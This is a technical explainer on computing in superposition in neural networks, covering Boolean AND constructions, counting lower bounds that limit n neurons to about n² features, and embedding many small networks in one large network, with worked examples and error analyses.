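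The targeted layer gives each gate its own random set of about √(n/s) neurons, again 50 in the example. Each of the gate's two features gets a random weight of +1 or −1 on each of these neurons, and every bias is −1. Both weights are +1 on about a quarter of the set, or 12 neurons. Apart from interference, these neurons output 1 when both features are active and 0 when only one is. The read-off averages their outputs, with an error of about s/√n.

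This fails when one feature appears in many gates. If "is in French" fed 1,000 gates with 50 neurons each, its 50,000 weights would be spread over 10,000 neurons, so any French text would contribute to nearly every neuron's input. To avoid this, the proof splits the gates into groups, each pairing a small set of heavily used features with a larger set of less used ones. Within a group, each heavily used feature gets its own block of neurons, and its gates use random subsets of that block. The French feature then interferes only with gates that use it.

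The written argument for this layer has gaps. The appendix states that the grouping follows by induction, but it omits the induction and leaves the sentence unfinished. The blocks can also be too small. Each gate needs about √n/s neurons, or 25 in the example, so 10,000 neurons allow at most 400 blocks. A circuit in which 1,000 features feed 1,000 gates each would leave only ten neurons per block. The condition on the size of the input errors seems to contain a misprint, since it multiplies by n where the argument requires dividing by n. As written, it would rule out all inputs in superposition.

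The random layers described earlier have a more detailed proof and may avoid these gaps, at least for fixed s. The network would read only the ANDs that the circuit needs and pass them to the correction layer, but each gate step could then take three layers instead of one.

### Running a whole circuit

Theorem 8 states that a circuit with m features per layer and depth L can run in a network of depth 2L and width about m^(2/3)·s², ignoring logarithmic factors. The network alternates gate layers with correction layers. The exponent 2/3 comes from setting m equal to the n^(3/2) limit and solving for the width n. The circuit's depth can be as large as any fixed power of m, because each correction layer brings the error back to the same level, so errors don't accumulate.

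The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which every layer of the circuit has at most s active features. "Negligible" means eventually smaller than 1/m^c for every c, so the total chance of failure over all the layers is also negligible. The randomness comes from the network's weights, so even an input chosen to cause errors will almost certainly work if it was chosen without knowledge of the weights. When s is fixed, there are only about m^s possible inputs, and the appendix shows that some choice of weights works for all of them.

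The paper gives only a short proof sketch for Theorem 8, and the sketch uses the universal AND for the gates rather than the targeted layer. Shi and colleagues note that the supporting material is a draft. The correction layer is the best-supported part, since they work through both the interference and the overlaps between codes in the appendix. The exponent 2/3 therefore looks sound, although the proof is incomplete.

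Even if the theorem holds exactly as stated, the factor s² limits its use. For a million features with ten active, this factor raises the width from 10,000 neurons to a million, or one per feature, before any logarithmic factors. The construction saves neurons only when s is well below m^(1/6).

So much width is needed partly because gates share neurons. Li and colleagues also analyse a multilayer computation in which each gate has its own threshold unit and the network writes each active result once into a shared vector. For ANDs with the cutoff halfway between the readings for one and two active features, their bound implies that about 16K·ln Q dimensions are enough, where K is the largest number of features active in the vector and Q is the total number of reads. With 45 active features and a million reads, that is about 10,000 dimensions, but the computation also needs a million threshold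 units, one for each read.

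## Why n neurons cannot compute more than about n² features

Each construction so far shows that some number of neurons is enough for a task. Proving that fewer cannot do it requires ruling out every possible setting of the weights. Adler and Shavit do this without analyzing how the network computes. They compare the number of different functions a network design would have to cover with the number of different settings its weights can take.

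### Telling functions apart

The argument starts from a fixed network design, which specifies the number of layers, their widths, the activation function, how features are encoded in the input, and how answers are read from the output. Only the parameters (the weights and biases) can change. For each function in some family, there must be a setting of the parameters that makes the network compute it.

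Suppose the input features are "is in French", "mentions a dog" and "is a recipe", and the network has to output the ANDs of two different pairs of them, in a specified order. Three features make three pairs, so there are three choices for the first output and two for the second, which gives six possible functions. If the parameters take up only two bits, they have four settings, so at least two of the functions must share a setting. The network behaves the same way for both, but any two of the six functions differ on some input, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The parameters therefore need at least three bits.

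Since b bits have 2ᵇ settings, a network needs at least log₂ K bits of parameters to be able to compute any function in a family of K. Adler and Shavit prove this by using the network to send messages. The sender looks up the function whose number matches the message and transmits the parameters of a network that computes it. The receiver runs the network on every input, recognises the function and recovers the message. If the parameters were shorter than the message, this would compress every possible message, which is impossible.

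The theorem allows parameter strings of different lengths, so a few functions can have short ones. But fewer than one function in a thousand can have a string more than ten bits shorter than log₂ K. The argument does not depend on how the network works, so changing the activation function does not avoid the limit.

### Counting lists of ANDs

The main family consists of ordered lists of m′ different pairwise ANDs of m features. With m = m′ = 1,000, the first output can be any of 499,500 ANDs, the second any of the remaining 499,499, and so on. Specifying each output takes about 18.9 bits, for a total of roughly 19,000. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 2,370 weights, or one square matrix 49 neurons wide.

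The published proof counts only part of this family. It fixes one set of m′ pairs and counts the m′! orders in which the network might have to output them. For large m′, log₂(m′!) is about m′·(log₂ m′ − 1.44), which gives the lower bound of Ω(m′ log m′) bits. For 1,000 outputs, log₂(m′!) is about 8,500 bits. Also counting the choice of pairs only roughly doubles the total. Features that appear in no AND can be ignored, so m is at most 2m′, and specifying each output's pair takes at most about 2 log₂ m′ bits.

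A network with L square weight matrices of width n and b bits per weight holds Lbn² bits. If L and b are constants, n² must be at least a constant times m′ log m′, so the network needs Ω(√(m′ log m′)) neurons. Adler and Shavit also give a construction whose width is within a factor of about √(log m′) of this lower bound.

The same inequality implies that n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) features. If m′ ≤ n, the bound holds because n is below n²/log n. If m′ > n, then log m′ > log n, so dividing the inequality by log m′ shows that m′ is at most a constant times n²/log n.

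With one 8-bit matrix and as many inputs as outputs, 10,000 neurons can compute at most about 17 million ANDs from an arbitrary list, and 20,000 neurons can compute at most about 63 million. The number of features that can be stored grows much faster with dimension. The formula for random directions with overlaps of at most 0.1 gives about 7 billion features in 10,000 dimensions and about 5 × 10²⁰ in 20,000.

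### Allowing for mistakes

In *A lay introduction to On the Complexity of Neural*, one of the researchers behind the 2024 constructions described the counting idea as arguably "obvious", but found that making it rigorous for networks that make errors was much harder than expected. (The post gives the bound as √(m/log m), dividing by the logarithm where the paper multiplies by it.)

If a network's errors are random and its answer to each input is right more than half the time, the receiver can run it repeatedly and take the most common answer. Errors that repeat on every run are harder to handle. If two functions differ on only one input, a network that is allowed one mistake can use the same parameters for both, so the proof can no longer count them separately.

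The choice of test inputs also matters. With 1,000 features, 499,500 inputs have exactly two features active, but only 1,000 of these switch on any output in a given list, so a network that always outputs 0 is right on 99.8% of them. Adler and Shavit test the network on just m′ inputs, each activating only one of the listed pairs. Each test input should switch on exactly one output, and the order of the list determines which.

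Now suppose the network may be wrong on up to a fraction α of the test inputs. From the m′! orders, Adler and Shavit select a subset in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2α of the test inputs. A network meant to compute order A differs from A on at most a fraction α. Any other order in the subset differs from A on more than 2α, so it differs from the network on more than α. The receiver can therefore identify A as the order in the subset nearest to the network. Error-correcting codes work the same way, with codewords spaced so far apart that a message with a few garbled symbols is still closest to the original.

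Suppose there are 1,000 outputs and 10% mistakes are allowed. We can build a large subset by picking any order, discarding every order that differs from it in at most 200 places, and repeating with those that are left. Each pick discards at most 1000!/800! orders, since there are that many ways to choose 200 places and rearrange what is in them. There are 1000! orders in total, so the subset has at least 800! orders and requires about 6,600 bits. With 40% mistakes, it has at least 200! orders and requires about 1,250 bits. For any fixed α below one half, the bound still grows as m′ log m′.

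A more direct count gives a slightly better result. Each setting of the parameters produces one pattern of answers on the test inputs. That pattern matches at most 1000!/900! of the 1000! possible orders with no more than 10% mistakes, so the design needs at least 900! settings, or about 7,500 bits. The count also works when the network is wrong on more than half of the test inputs, so the limit of one half comes from the coding argument, not from the task.

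### Whether the order matters

Adler and Shavit apply the same counting argument to the neural permutation problem, which involves no logic. The network must output its m input features in whatever order its parameters specify. The parameters must distinguish m! orders, so they need Ω(m log m) bits, as they do for computing m ANDs. The proof for ANDs is in effect the same, because on the test inputs each list only determines which pair goes to which output. The bound therefore comes from routing answers to the right outputs, and would be just as high if computing the ANDs themselves took no parameters.

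A real network may not need its features in any particular order, because if two features swap places, the next layer can swap the weights that read them. Adler and Shavit accept that their sharpest bounds may therefore overstate the limits for tasks where order is irrelevant. They prove weaker bounds for that case, in which the network has to compute the right set of ANDs but may output them in any order.

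For 1,000 features and 1,000 ANDs, identifying the set of ANDs takes about 10,400 bits. The bound grows as m′ log m as long as the list contains only a small share of all pairs, but it weakens as the list fills up. If the list contains half of the 499,500 pairs, each AND requires about 2 bits, compared with 18.5 when the order matters. If it contains every pair, as in the universal AND, there is only one possible set and the count gives no bound.

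If the network can also make mistakes on just under an eighth of the test inputs, the proven bound falls to Ω(m′) bits. The proof takes 2m′ pairs, of which each function uses m′, and writes each choice as a string of 2m′ ones and zeros. It then uses an error-correcting code in which any two strings differ in at least a quarter of their places. This gives about 0.18 bits per AND. (The count also includes strings that choose more or fewer than m′ pairs, but correcting this would cost only a few bits.)

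| Requirement for 1,000 features and 1,000 ANDs | Bits | Width of one square 8-bit matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Any ANDs, in a specified order | 18,900 | 49 |
| A fixed set of ANDs, in a specified order | 8,500 | 33 |
| The same, with 10% mistakes | 6,600 | 29 |
| Any set of ANDs, in any order | 10,400 | 37 |
| The same, with just under 12.5% mistakes | 180 | 5 |

The last figure is low because the constant is small, but the figure grows in proportion to m′. The network therefore needs on the order of √m′ neurons, so n neurons can compute at most O(n²) features. If the list contains at most half of all pairs, leaving the order unspecified removes only the logarithmic factor from the proven limit.

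### One function or a whole family

The count doesn't measure how hard any single function is to compute. A designer who needs only one list of ANDs can build it into the network, so no bits are needed to select it. This is why the universal AND layer of Hänni and colleagues, whose width grows more slowly than any power of m, doesn't contradict the bound. Their approximate read-offs can't explain the gap, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, any read-off with an error below one half becomes exact once a cutoff is applied.

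The universal AND layer makes the AND of every pair available, but a user who wants 1,000 particular ANDs in a particular order still has to choose 1,000 read-offs, and specifying them takes the 19,000 bits. In a deep network, the next weight matrix has to apply the read-offs, so its weights must hold this information. A 40-by-40 matrix with 8-bit weights holds 12,800 bits, which is too few for an arbitrary list of 1,000 ANDs no matter how well the previous layer works. This also explains how Li and colleagues can read a number of gates that grows exponentially with the width of the stored vector, since that width doesn't count the weights of the threshold units.

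A trained language model also computes a single function, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. Adler and Shavit reply that an architecture has to be able to learn many different functions, depending on its training data. They sketch a possible proof based on randomly shuffling a training text of r words. If nearly every shuffle led to a noticeably different trained model, the architecture would need Ω(r log r) bits. They don't prove that shuffling has this effect, and the assumption is strong, because a model too small to memorise the order of the words would probably learn much the same thing from most shuffles.

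But almost every list in the family needs close to the full number of bits. The chance that a randomly drawn list can be specified with 100 fewer bits is below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A single network can therefore be much smaller than the bound only if its features follow a pattern that allows a shorter description, as "all pairs" does. If the features are closer to an arbitrary collection of facts, the bound is a reasonable guide even for one network.

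### From bits to neurons

The bound on parameter bits holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. The bound on neurons needs further assumptions about the shape of the network and the precision of its weights.

By this count, a deeper network can be narrower. Ten matrices of width 16 hold slightly more bits than one of width 49, so counting alone would allow a ten-layer network with 16 neurons per layer to compute any list of 1,000 ANDs. If the depth grows in proportion to n, the limit rises from n²/log n to n³/log n. The n² limit therefore applies to each weight matrix, and to the whole network only when the depth is constant.

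The bound also requires square matrices. If 1,000 features arrive as 1,000 separate numbers, the first matrix has 1,000 columns, and the weights of three neurons can hold 24,000 bits, so the count places almost no limit on the width. Hänni and colleagues assume inputs of this kind in their polylogarithmic version of the universal AND, which is another reason it doesn't conflict with the bound.

Extra digits of precision in a neuron's weights add only limited capacity, even though a weight with unlimited digits could hold any amount of information. This supports the precision assumption, which seems to be the weakest of these. In *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, Xie (2026) counted the different functions that one threshold neuron with n Boolean inputs can compute. The neuron's capacity is almost exactly n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits, however precise its weights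 are. With 50 inputs, that is about 2,290 bits, or about 45 for each of its 50 weights and its bias.

Even this overstates what the neuron can use for sparse ANDs, because it counts behaviour on all 2⁵⁰ possible inputs. With two of 1,000 features active, only 499,500 inputs occur. A standard geometric count of the ways a plane can divide that many points shows that a neuron with 49 inputs can use at most about 14 bits per parameter. By the same count, a single layer of threshold neurons with unlimited precision would need at least 36 neurons to compute arbitrary ordered lists of 1,000 ANDs, compared with 49 neurons at 8 bits per weight. The useful bits per weight grow only as log m′, which cancels the logarithm in the bound and leaves a limit of O(n²) features. ReLU neurons pass real numbers to the next layer, so this count doesn't cover them.

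Noise leads to a similar limit in at least one construction. *Circuits in Superposition 2* considers T small networks, each w neurons wide, that share one large network with n neurons per layer. If z of them are active at once, the error on every small network stays below the signal only up to about T = n²/(z²w²), ignoring logarithmic factors. This limit comes from an error analysis of one design, so a better design might exceed it. The counting bound covers every design but doesn't depend on z, so we can't tell from it whether activating more small networks at once must reduce the number that fit.

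## A construction that nearly reaches the limit

The counting argument leaves open whether any network comes close to computing n² features. Adler and Shavit show that one can. Their construction turns any list of m′ pairwise ANDs into a network with O(√m′ · log m′) neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and every output neuron has exactly the right value, 0 or 1. The basic version allows at most two active features.

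### Compressing features and reading them back

The construction gives each of the m features a code, a random set of neurons. The compression matrix C has a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Each entry is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a code contains about k = pn of the n neurons, with k proportional to log m. Multiplying C by the vector of feature values activates the neurons in the codes of the active features.

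The decompression matrix D reads each feature by averaging the neurons in its code. The result is 1 for an active feature, because all of its neurons are on. For an inactive feature, it is the fraction of its neurons that it shares with active features.

Suppose a million features each have a code of 20 neurons in a layer of 100,000. Two codes share 0.004 neurons on average, so when one feature is active, about 99.6% of the others read exactly 0. Nearly all the rest read 1/20, or 0.05. The average squared error is 0.004 × 0.05², which equals 1/n. This is about the minimum for any linear read-off under the bound proved by Borobia and colleagues. The sparse codes concentrate the interference in a small fraction of the features without reducing the total.

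Rounding each reading at a cutoff of one half would then recover every feature exactly, but it would take a million units. The network therefore has to round at a stage where it has only n numbers.

### Rearranging features in compressed form

Adler and Shavit first solve the permutation problem from their lower bound, in which the network must output its features in a given order. The network computes CPDx, where x is the compressed input. The matrix D unpacks the m features, P reorders them and C packs them again. C and D each have a side of length m, but their product CPD is an n-by-n matrix. The designer multiplies it out in advance, so the network never holds the million feature readings as activations.

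Each neuron now adds up the readings of all the features whose codes include it, about 200 in the example. Most are exactly 0, but a few are 0.05. With s active features, the average total is sk²m/n², or 0.08 for two active features. Two layers of ReLUs then round each neuron's value v:

y = ReLU(v − ¼), followed by 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

Values up to ¼ become 0 and values of ¾ or more become 1. Anything in between stays in between, so the noise must not exceed ¼. Since k is proportional to log m, this requires n to grow as √m · log m. No design could do much better, because the counting bound rules out widths well below √(m log m). Adler and Shavit add that in a layer much narrower than this, the noise makes the order of the features impossible to recover, even with unlimited computing power.

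The growth rate leaves out large constants. In the example, the average noise is well below ¼, but the noise exceeds ¼ in about 0.6% of the neurons, or 600, compared with the 40 that should be on. By a rough calculation, making the rounding correct for every pair of active features takes about a million neurons for a million features, which saves nothing. For a billion features it takes about 45 million neurons, or one for every 22 features. Interference in this design only adds to a value, so a neuron that should be on never falls below 1, and the rounding step could ignore everything up to 0.9. A million features would then need about 150,000 neurons.

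### Giving each AND its own neurons

For ANDs, the simplest case is a list in which each feature appears at most once. Adler and Shavit give each AND its own random code and route both of its inputs to that set of neurons, which they call an output channel. The network computes

x₁ = R(C₁′D₁ · R(C₀D₀x₀ − 1)),

where R is the rounding step. D₀ reads the input features. In C₀, the columns for the two inputs of an AND are identical, and both contain the AND's channel. With a bias of −1, a channel neuron gives 2 − 1 = 1 if both inputs are active and 0 if only one is. D₁ averages over each channel, and C₁′ writes the results in fresh random codes for the next layer.

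A toy network with 14 neurons per layer shows the steps. It has four features and computes two ANDs, "French and dog" and "recipe and rhymes". It is far too small to save neurons, and its codes are hand-picked to make the overlaps easy to follow.

| Code | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Input codes | French 1, 2, 3, 4; dog 5, 6, 7, 8; recipe 1, 9, 10, 11; rhymes 5, 12, 13, 14 |
| Output channels | French and dog 2, 5, 8, 11; recipe and rhymes 2, 6, 9, 13 |
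| Codes for the next layer | French and dog 1, 6, 7, 12; recipe and rhymes 3, 4, 9, 14 |

The first column of the trace below is for a French text about a dog, which should switch on one of the two ANDs. The second is for a French recipe with no dog and no rhymes, which should switch on neither.

| Step | French text about a dog | French recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Input neurons that are on | 1 to 8 | 1 to 4, 9 to 11 |
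| Readings of French, dog, recipe, rhymes (D₀) | 1, 1, ¼, ¼ | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Sum on neurons 5, 8, 11 (French and dog) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum on neurons 6, 9, 13 (recipe and rhymes) | ½ | 1 |
| Sum on neuron 2 (in both channels) | 2½ | 2 |
| The same three after subtracting 1 and rounding | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Averages over the two channels (D₁) | 1, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| Values in the next layer's codes (C₁′) | 1 and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
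| After rounding | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

On the French recipe, neuron 2 receives one input from each channel and outputs a false 1. Rounding that neuron's output can't help, because a true AND would also produce 1. Averaging over the channel reduces the false 1 to ¼, and rounding then removes it. This is why the network unpacks and repacks its results instead of passing the channels straight to the next layer.

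As with permutations, the designer multiplies out C₀D₀ and C₁′D₁ in advance. In the toy network, neuron 8 of the middle layer has a weight of ¼ from each of the input neurons 1 to 8. The weights in a large network are also mostly 0 or small multiples of about 1/k, so they take only a constant number of bits each on average, which matches the precision that the lower bound assumes.

Output channels differ from the random subsets of neurons that Hänni and colleagues use for the universal AND, which Adler and Shavit call input channels. A feature's input channel doesn't depend on which ANDs use the feature, and each AND is read from whichever neurons its two features happen to share. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reports that output channels, as codes shared by a feature's inputs, also arise in trained networks.

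### Features that feed many ANDs

The feature influence of an input is the number of outputs it can affect, meaning outputs that change when the input changes, for at least one setting of the other inputs. In a list of ANDs, a feature's influence is the number of ANDs that include it.

When a feature feeds several ANDs, its column in C₀ covers all of their channels. With 100 million ANDs, the layer has 5√m′ · ln m′ neurons, or about 920,000, and each channel has about 18. A feature that feeds 100 ANDs has weights to about 1,840 neurons. Two such features share about four neurons by accident, and each of those outputs a false 1 when both features are active. A neuron in the next layer adds up the averages of about 2,000 ANDs, so the false 1s add noise of about 0.008 to its input. If both features feed 1,000 ANDs, they share about 370 neurons by accident and the noise rises to 0.8, well above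 the limit of ¼.

In general, the accidental overlap grows with the square of the influence. Up to an influence of about m′^¼, which is 100 here, it stays at most proportional to log m′, as the size of a channel does. Well above that, there are too many false 1s for the next rounding step to remove. Adler and Shavit therefore call a feature light if it feeds at most m′^¼ ANDs and heavy otherwise, and they handle the combinations separately:

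| Inputs of the AND | Design |
|---|---|
| Both light | Output channels |
| Both heavy | Input channels, with each feature on a random 1/m′^¼ of the neurons |
| One light, one heavy with influence up to √m′ | The heavy feature has an input channel, and the light one uses a random part of it |
| One light, one heavy with influence above √m′ | The heavy feature covers a constant fraction of the neurons, and the light one a small random set |

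Each of the four cases has its own block of neurons, so the cases don't interfere with each other. The last matrix of the previous layer copies each feature into the blocks that need it.

Input channels suit heavy features because one code serves all of a feature's ANDs. But they are noisy, since each neuron has to read a fixed share of all the features, 1% in the example. If a different light feature filled each of the list's 200 million input slots, each neuron would read two million features, and their small false readings would add up to about 80. At most two million features can be heavy, since each fills more than 100 slots, so their false readings add up to at most about 0.8. A layer a few times wider would bring that below ¼.

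The mixed ANDs are the hardest. If one feature appeared in all 100 million ANDs, each with a different light partner, an input channel covering 1% of the layer would be far too crowded, because each neuron in it would read about a million light features, with a total false reading of about 40. A wider channel solves this, but two channels that wide overlap on a constant fraction of the layer, so false 1s appear everywhere when both features are active.

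Adler and Shavit add a single neuron to detect this case. It has a weight of 1 from every feature with influence above √m′ and a bias of −1, so it outputs 0 if at most one of them is active and 1 if two are. Its output feeds into every AND in the block with a large negative weight, which forces them all to 0. This is correct because when the only two active features are both heavy, no AND with a light input can be true. If the AND of the two is on the list, the block for pairs of heavy features computes it. The detector receives no interference, because there are at most √m′ such features and each can have its own input neurons.

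Adler and Shavit think the low-influence case most resembles real networks, but they offer no measurements. For some other functions, such as OR, high influence prevents superposition, because a feature that feeds many ORs switches them all on by itself and the outputs are no longer sparse.

### Running many layers

Rounding returns every neuron to exactly 0 or 1, so the next layer starts with no error. Adler and Shavit can therefore chain any number of layers without errors building up. Each step of the circuit takes four layers of ReLUs, two for each rounding.

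The guarantee also covers every permitted input. The only randomness is in the designer's draw of the codes, and an unlucky draw can fail on some pairs of features. The designer can test each layer on every pair and redraw if one fails, although a million features have 500 billion pairs.

With only two active features, however, a chain of AND layers can compute little. Two active features form one pair, so at most one AND is true, and a second layer of ANDs would output only zeros. Passing the two original features along as well would make three active features, which is more than the basic version allows. An AND of several features has the same problem. Adler and Shavit build it as a tree of pairwise ANDs, which takes three rounds for eight features, but the result can only be true when all eight are active.

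### More than two active features

The neuron that detects two active heavy features is the main obstacle. If two heavy features and a light one are active, this neuron suppresses the mixed ANDs even when one of them is true.

To get around this, Adler and Shavit run many copies of the network in pairs. Within each pair, a coin toss for each feature decides which copy receives it. A copy computes an AND correctly if it receives both of the AND's active inputs and no other active feature. With s active features, this happens in one of a pair's two copies with probability 1/2^(s−1). A gate in each copy sets its output to zero if the copy holds more than two active features. The network then adds the copies' outputs and caps the total at 1.

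To compute every AND correctly on every permitted input, the network needs a number of copies that grows as s · 2^s · log m. It therefore computes in superposition, for large enough m′, only while s is at most a small multiple of log m′. With a million features, I roughly calculate that it needs about 280 copies when three features are active and about 26,000 when eight are.

These copies cancel the saving even at large sizes. With 100 million features, 100 million ANDs and three active features, the network needs about 380 copies. Each copy handles about a quarter of the ANDs and needs about 430,000 neurons, if the constant is the same as in the earlier example. The total is about 160 million neurons, more than the 100 million that the obvious design needs at one per AND.

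## Fitting many small networks into one large one

The constructions so far compute logic gates, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. In October 2024, researchers at Apollo Research extended the idea to whole neural networks. They merged T small networks, each with its own task, into one large network that performs all T tasks, provided that any single input requires only a few of them. A small network is active when the input requires its task, and z is the largest number active at once.

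Suppose each small network has four neurons per layer and the large one has 1,000. If every small network had its own neurons, only 250 would fit. But the large network has a million weights between neighbouring layers, and each small network needs only 16, so there are enough weights for 62,500 small networks. The researchers argued that capacity scales with the number of weights. Up to logarithmic factors, their large network needs about z times as many parameters as all the small networks combined. No design could use far fewer parameters than the small networks have in total, by a counting argument like Adler and Shavit's.

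The 2024 calculation was right for one layer but wrong for several. It bounded the interference that active networks cause within a layer, but did not track the small errors this interference leaves in the readings of all the inactive networks. The next layer multiplies those errors by weights and sums them, and after a few layers they overwhelm the signal. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, published by Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq in June 2025, repaired the construction and kept the conclusion about weights.

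### Copying each small neuron onto several large ones

In the repaired design, each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a weight matrix and applies a ReLU. Each layer's n neurons form w blocks of n/w neurons, where w is the width of a small network. The first neuron of every small network goes into the first block, the second neuron into the second block, and so on. Two neurons of the same small network therefore never share a large neuron, which matters because they are often active together.

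Each small neuron has c evenly spaced copies within its block, with spacings chosen so that any two small neurons share at most one large neuron. With three copies, spacings of 5 and 7 meet this condition, since positions 0, 5, 10 and 0, 7, 14 have only position 0 in common. Spacings of 1 and 2 don't, since positions 0, 1, 2 and 0, 2, 4 have both 0 and 2 in common.

This rule limits how many small networks fit. With 250 positions in a block and six copies per small neuron, each small neuron uses 15 pairs of positions, and no other small neuron may use any of those pairs. The block has 31,125 pairs, so at most 2,075 small networks can fit. The researchers' method for choosing spacings, which is based on prime factors, fits 557.

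The weight matrix of the large network is a sum over the small ones:

W = Σₜ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ.

Uₜ averages over the copies to recover the activations of small network t, wₜ is its weight matrix, and Eₜ writes the results to the copies of that network's neurons in the next layer.

The design also reshuffles the positions at every layer, so small networks that share a neuron in one layer usually don't in the next. Otherwise, an active network would disturb its neighbours, which would pass the disturbance back in the next layer. With the numbers above, reshuffling reduces the mean squared error from this feedback to about a seventh.

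### Where the errors come from

One example has n = 1,000, w = 4, c = 6, T = 557 and activations of size about 1. The small networks then have 2,228 neurons per layer in total, or about 2.2 for each neuron in a layer of the large network.

The overlap error arises because active networks share neurons with others. Suppose A is active and B is not, so B should read 0. Each has six copies among 250 positions, so the probability that they share a neuron in any given block is about 6 × 6/250, or 14%. When they do, one of the six values in B's average belongs to A, which puts B's reading off by a sixth of A's value. The mean squared error is therefore 0.144/36 = 0.004, which equals w/n. The number of copies, c, cancels out of this average but limits the worst case. With z active networks, the mean squared error on an inactive one is zw/n, and its reading can be off by at most about z/c.

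The propagation error appears one layer later. An inactive network's activations are zero, but its weights are still part of the large matrix. Each active network shares neurons with about 80 inactive ones in every block, and their weights multiply readings that are slightly off and add the results to the shared neurons. All T networks can contribute. Each has a mean squared error of zw/n, of which a fraction w/n leaks into any given active network, so the total is

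T × (w/n) × (zw/n) = zTw²/n².

In the example, with one active network, this is 0.0089, so the typical error is 0.094. The overlap error on an active network is about (z − 1)w/n, since only the other active networks contribute. The propagation error is larger by a factor of about Tw/n, the number of small neurons per large neuron. In superposition this factor is above 1, so propagation error dominates from layer 2 onwards. Layer 1 has no propagation error, because the designer can choose the input layout and build the first multiplication into it without interference.

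If nothing filtered the errors, their mean square would grow by the same factor of Tw/n at every layer, or by a factor of about 3,000 over ten layers in the example. Linsefors and Bushnaq avoid this by requiring each inactive network to output exactly zero when its inputs contain a little noise. Neurons that serve only inactive networks then stay off, so noise can pass only through neurons that an active network is using. With one active network, that is at most 24 of the 1,000 neurons. Errors in inactive networks no longer build up, and the mean squared error in active ones grows by only about zTw²/n² per layer. The small networks must also not amplify noise while active.

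Noise can also turn a ReLU on when it should be off, or the reverse. This adds nothing to the estimate, because the resulting output error is smaller than the noise, which the other two terms already count in full. For example, if the correct input is −0.3 and the noise is 0.4, the neuron outputs 0.1 instead of 0. If the correct input is 0.2 and the noise is −0.5, it outputs 0 instead of 0.2.

### How many small networks fit

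For the typical error to stay small, zTw²/n² must be well below 1, so T can grow to about n²/(zw²). Keeping every small network accurate on every input is harder. There are roughly Tᶻ combinations of active networks, and the largest of N random errors is about √(2 ln N) times the typical one. Since ln(Tᶻ) is z ln T, the condition gains another factor of z and a logarithm:

T = Õ(n²/(z²w²)).

This formula treats the errors as independent draws from a normal distribution. The normal approximation is reasonable because each error is a sum of many small contributions, but the errors aren't quite independent because the positions of the copies are the same for every input. In the example with one active network, the largest error in layer 2 would be about 0.33, compared with a typical error of 0.094. The formula also ignores that errors in active networks build up from layer to layer, so a deeper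 large network can hold fewer small networks at the same accuracy unless extra layers correct the errors.

As with single features, storage capacity grows much faster with n than computing capacity. Linsefors (2024) estimated in *Some costs of superposition* that n neurons can hold about exp(n/(8s)) features when s are active. If each small network has w neurons and z networks are active, then s = zw, and the n neurons can store the activations of about (1/w)·exp(n/(8zw)) networks. For n = 1,000, w = 4 and z = 1, that is about 9 trillion networks, compared with 62,500 from the formula for computing.

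Linsefors derived the estimate from the worst-case overlap between directions. A commenter objected that the typical overlap is 1/√n, smaller by a factor of √(8 ln m). The estimate is still exponential in n after this correction. Vompa's bound for random directions also gives about exp(n/(8s)) features when read-offs may be off by up to one half. Garg and colleagues cover every combination of active features, which lowers the number but leaves it exponential in n.

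### Each small network needs to use few neurons

The filtering works only if each small network uses a small share of the large network's neurons. A neuron that lets an active network's signal through also lets through noise from every inactive network connected to it. If the active networks used most of the layer, most of the noise would pass.

Dense random layers, where every neuron contributed to every reading, did well on the universal AND, but they computed in a single step from clean inputs, and the propagation error starts only at the second step. Linsefors trained toy networks with one computing layer and found that their circuits did not connect sparsely to the neurons. The connections became sparse after Linsefors added noise to the inputs to imitate later layers of a deep network. This evidence is preliminary, and the networks were trained on mean squared error, which does little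 to keep different circuits apart. Still, experiments with one layer and clean inputs leave out the main difficulty of computing in superposition.

Sparse connections don't imply that few neurons are on. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, about 20% of the neurons in the fully connected layers are on at a time, far more than the 24 in 1,000 in the example. A network can also block noise with neurons that are on. On the upper flat part of a step built from two ReLUs, like those in the Boolean correction layer, both neurons are on, but small changes in the input don't change the step's output.

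### A test with rotating vectors

The researchers then built the design by hand, without any training. In their test, each small network rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, once per layer. Plain rotations fail the noise requirement, since rotating a little noise gives the same amount of noise. The researchers therefore added an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the small network is active and 0 if it isn't. The next layer computes

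x′ = ReLU(Rx + 2α − 1) − α,

where R rotates the vector x, whose length is at most 1. When α is 1, this is ReLU(Rx + 1) − 1, and since Rx + 1 is never negative, the result is Rx. When α is 0, the input to the ReLU is about −1 and the result is 0, even if x contains some noise.

The on-indicator also passes through a step function at every layer, ReLU(2α − ½) − ReLU(2α − 3/2), which is 0 when α is below ¼ and 1 when it is above ¾. A single ReLU would double errors at each layer, as uncorrected AND gates do. The vector and the indicator take two neurons each, so w = 4.

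When the network was built, interference accumulated in one direction because all the small networks process their on-indicators with the same weights. The 2025 design had assumed that the weights of different networks are uncorrelated. The researchers split each weight matrix into the average over all small networks and a remainder that differs between them. They embedded the average separately, with slightly negative weights between unrelated neurons so that the interference averages to zero.

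The main test used the dimensions of the running example: n = 1,000, T = 557 and six copies of each small neuron. The small networks had six layers, counting the input, so they performed five rotations. The researchers ran the large network once for each small network alone, and also for 55,700 random pairs and 55,700 random triples of small networks. They compared the length of the error with 1, the error from always guessing the zero vector.

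| Small networks active | Rotations for which the average error beats the guess | Rotations for which every small network beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First four | First two |
| 2 | First three | First only |
| 3 | First three | None |

The error formula works well while errors are small, especially in the first layer with one active network. For one active network, a refined version predicts a mean squared error of about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, but the measured value was at least 1. The formula predicts steady growth from layer to layer, whereas the measured errors grew faster and faster.

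The cause was noise that switched on neurons belonging only to inactive networks. These neurons then pass more noise, which switches on more neurons. The researchers call this runaway process a "seizure". It seems to start in the on-indicators of inactive networks, where an error above ¼ passes through the step function into the next layer.

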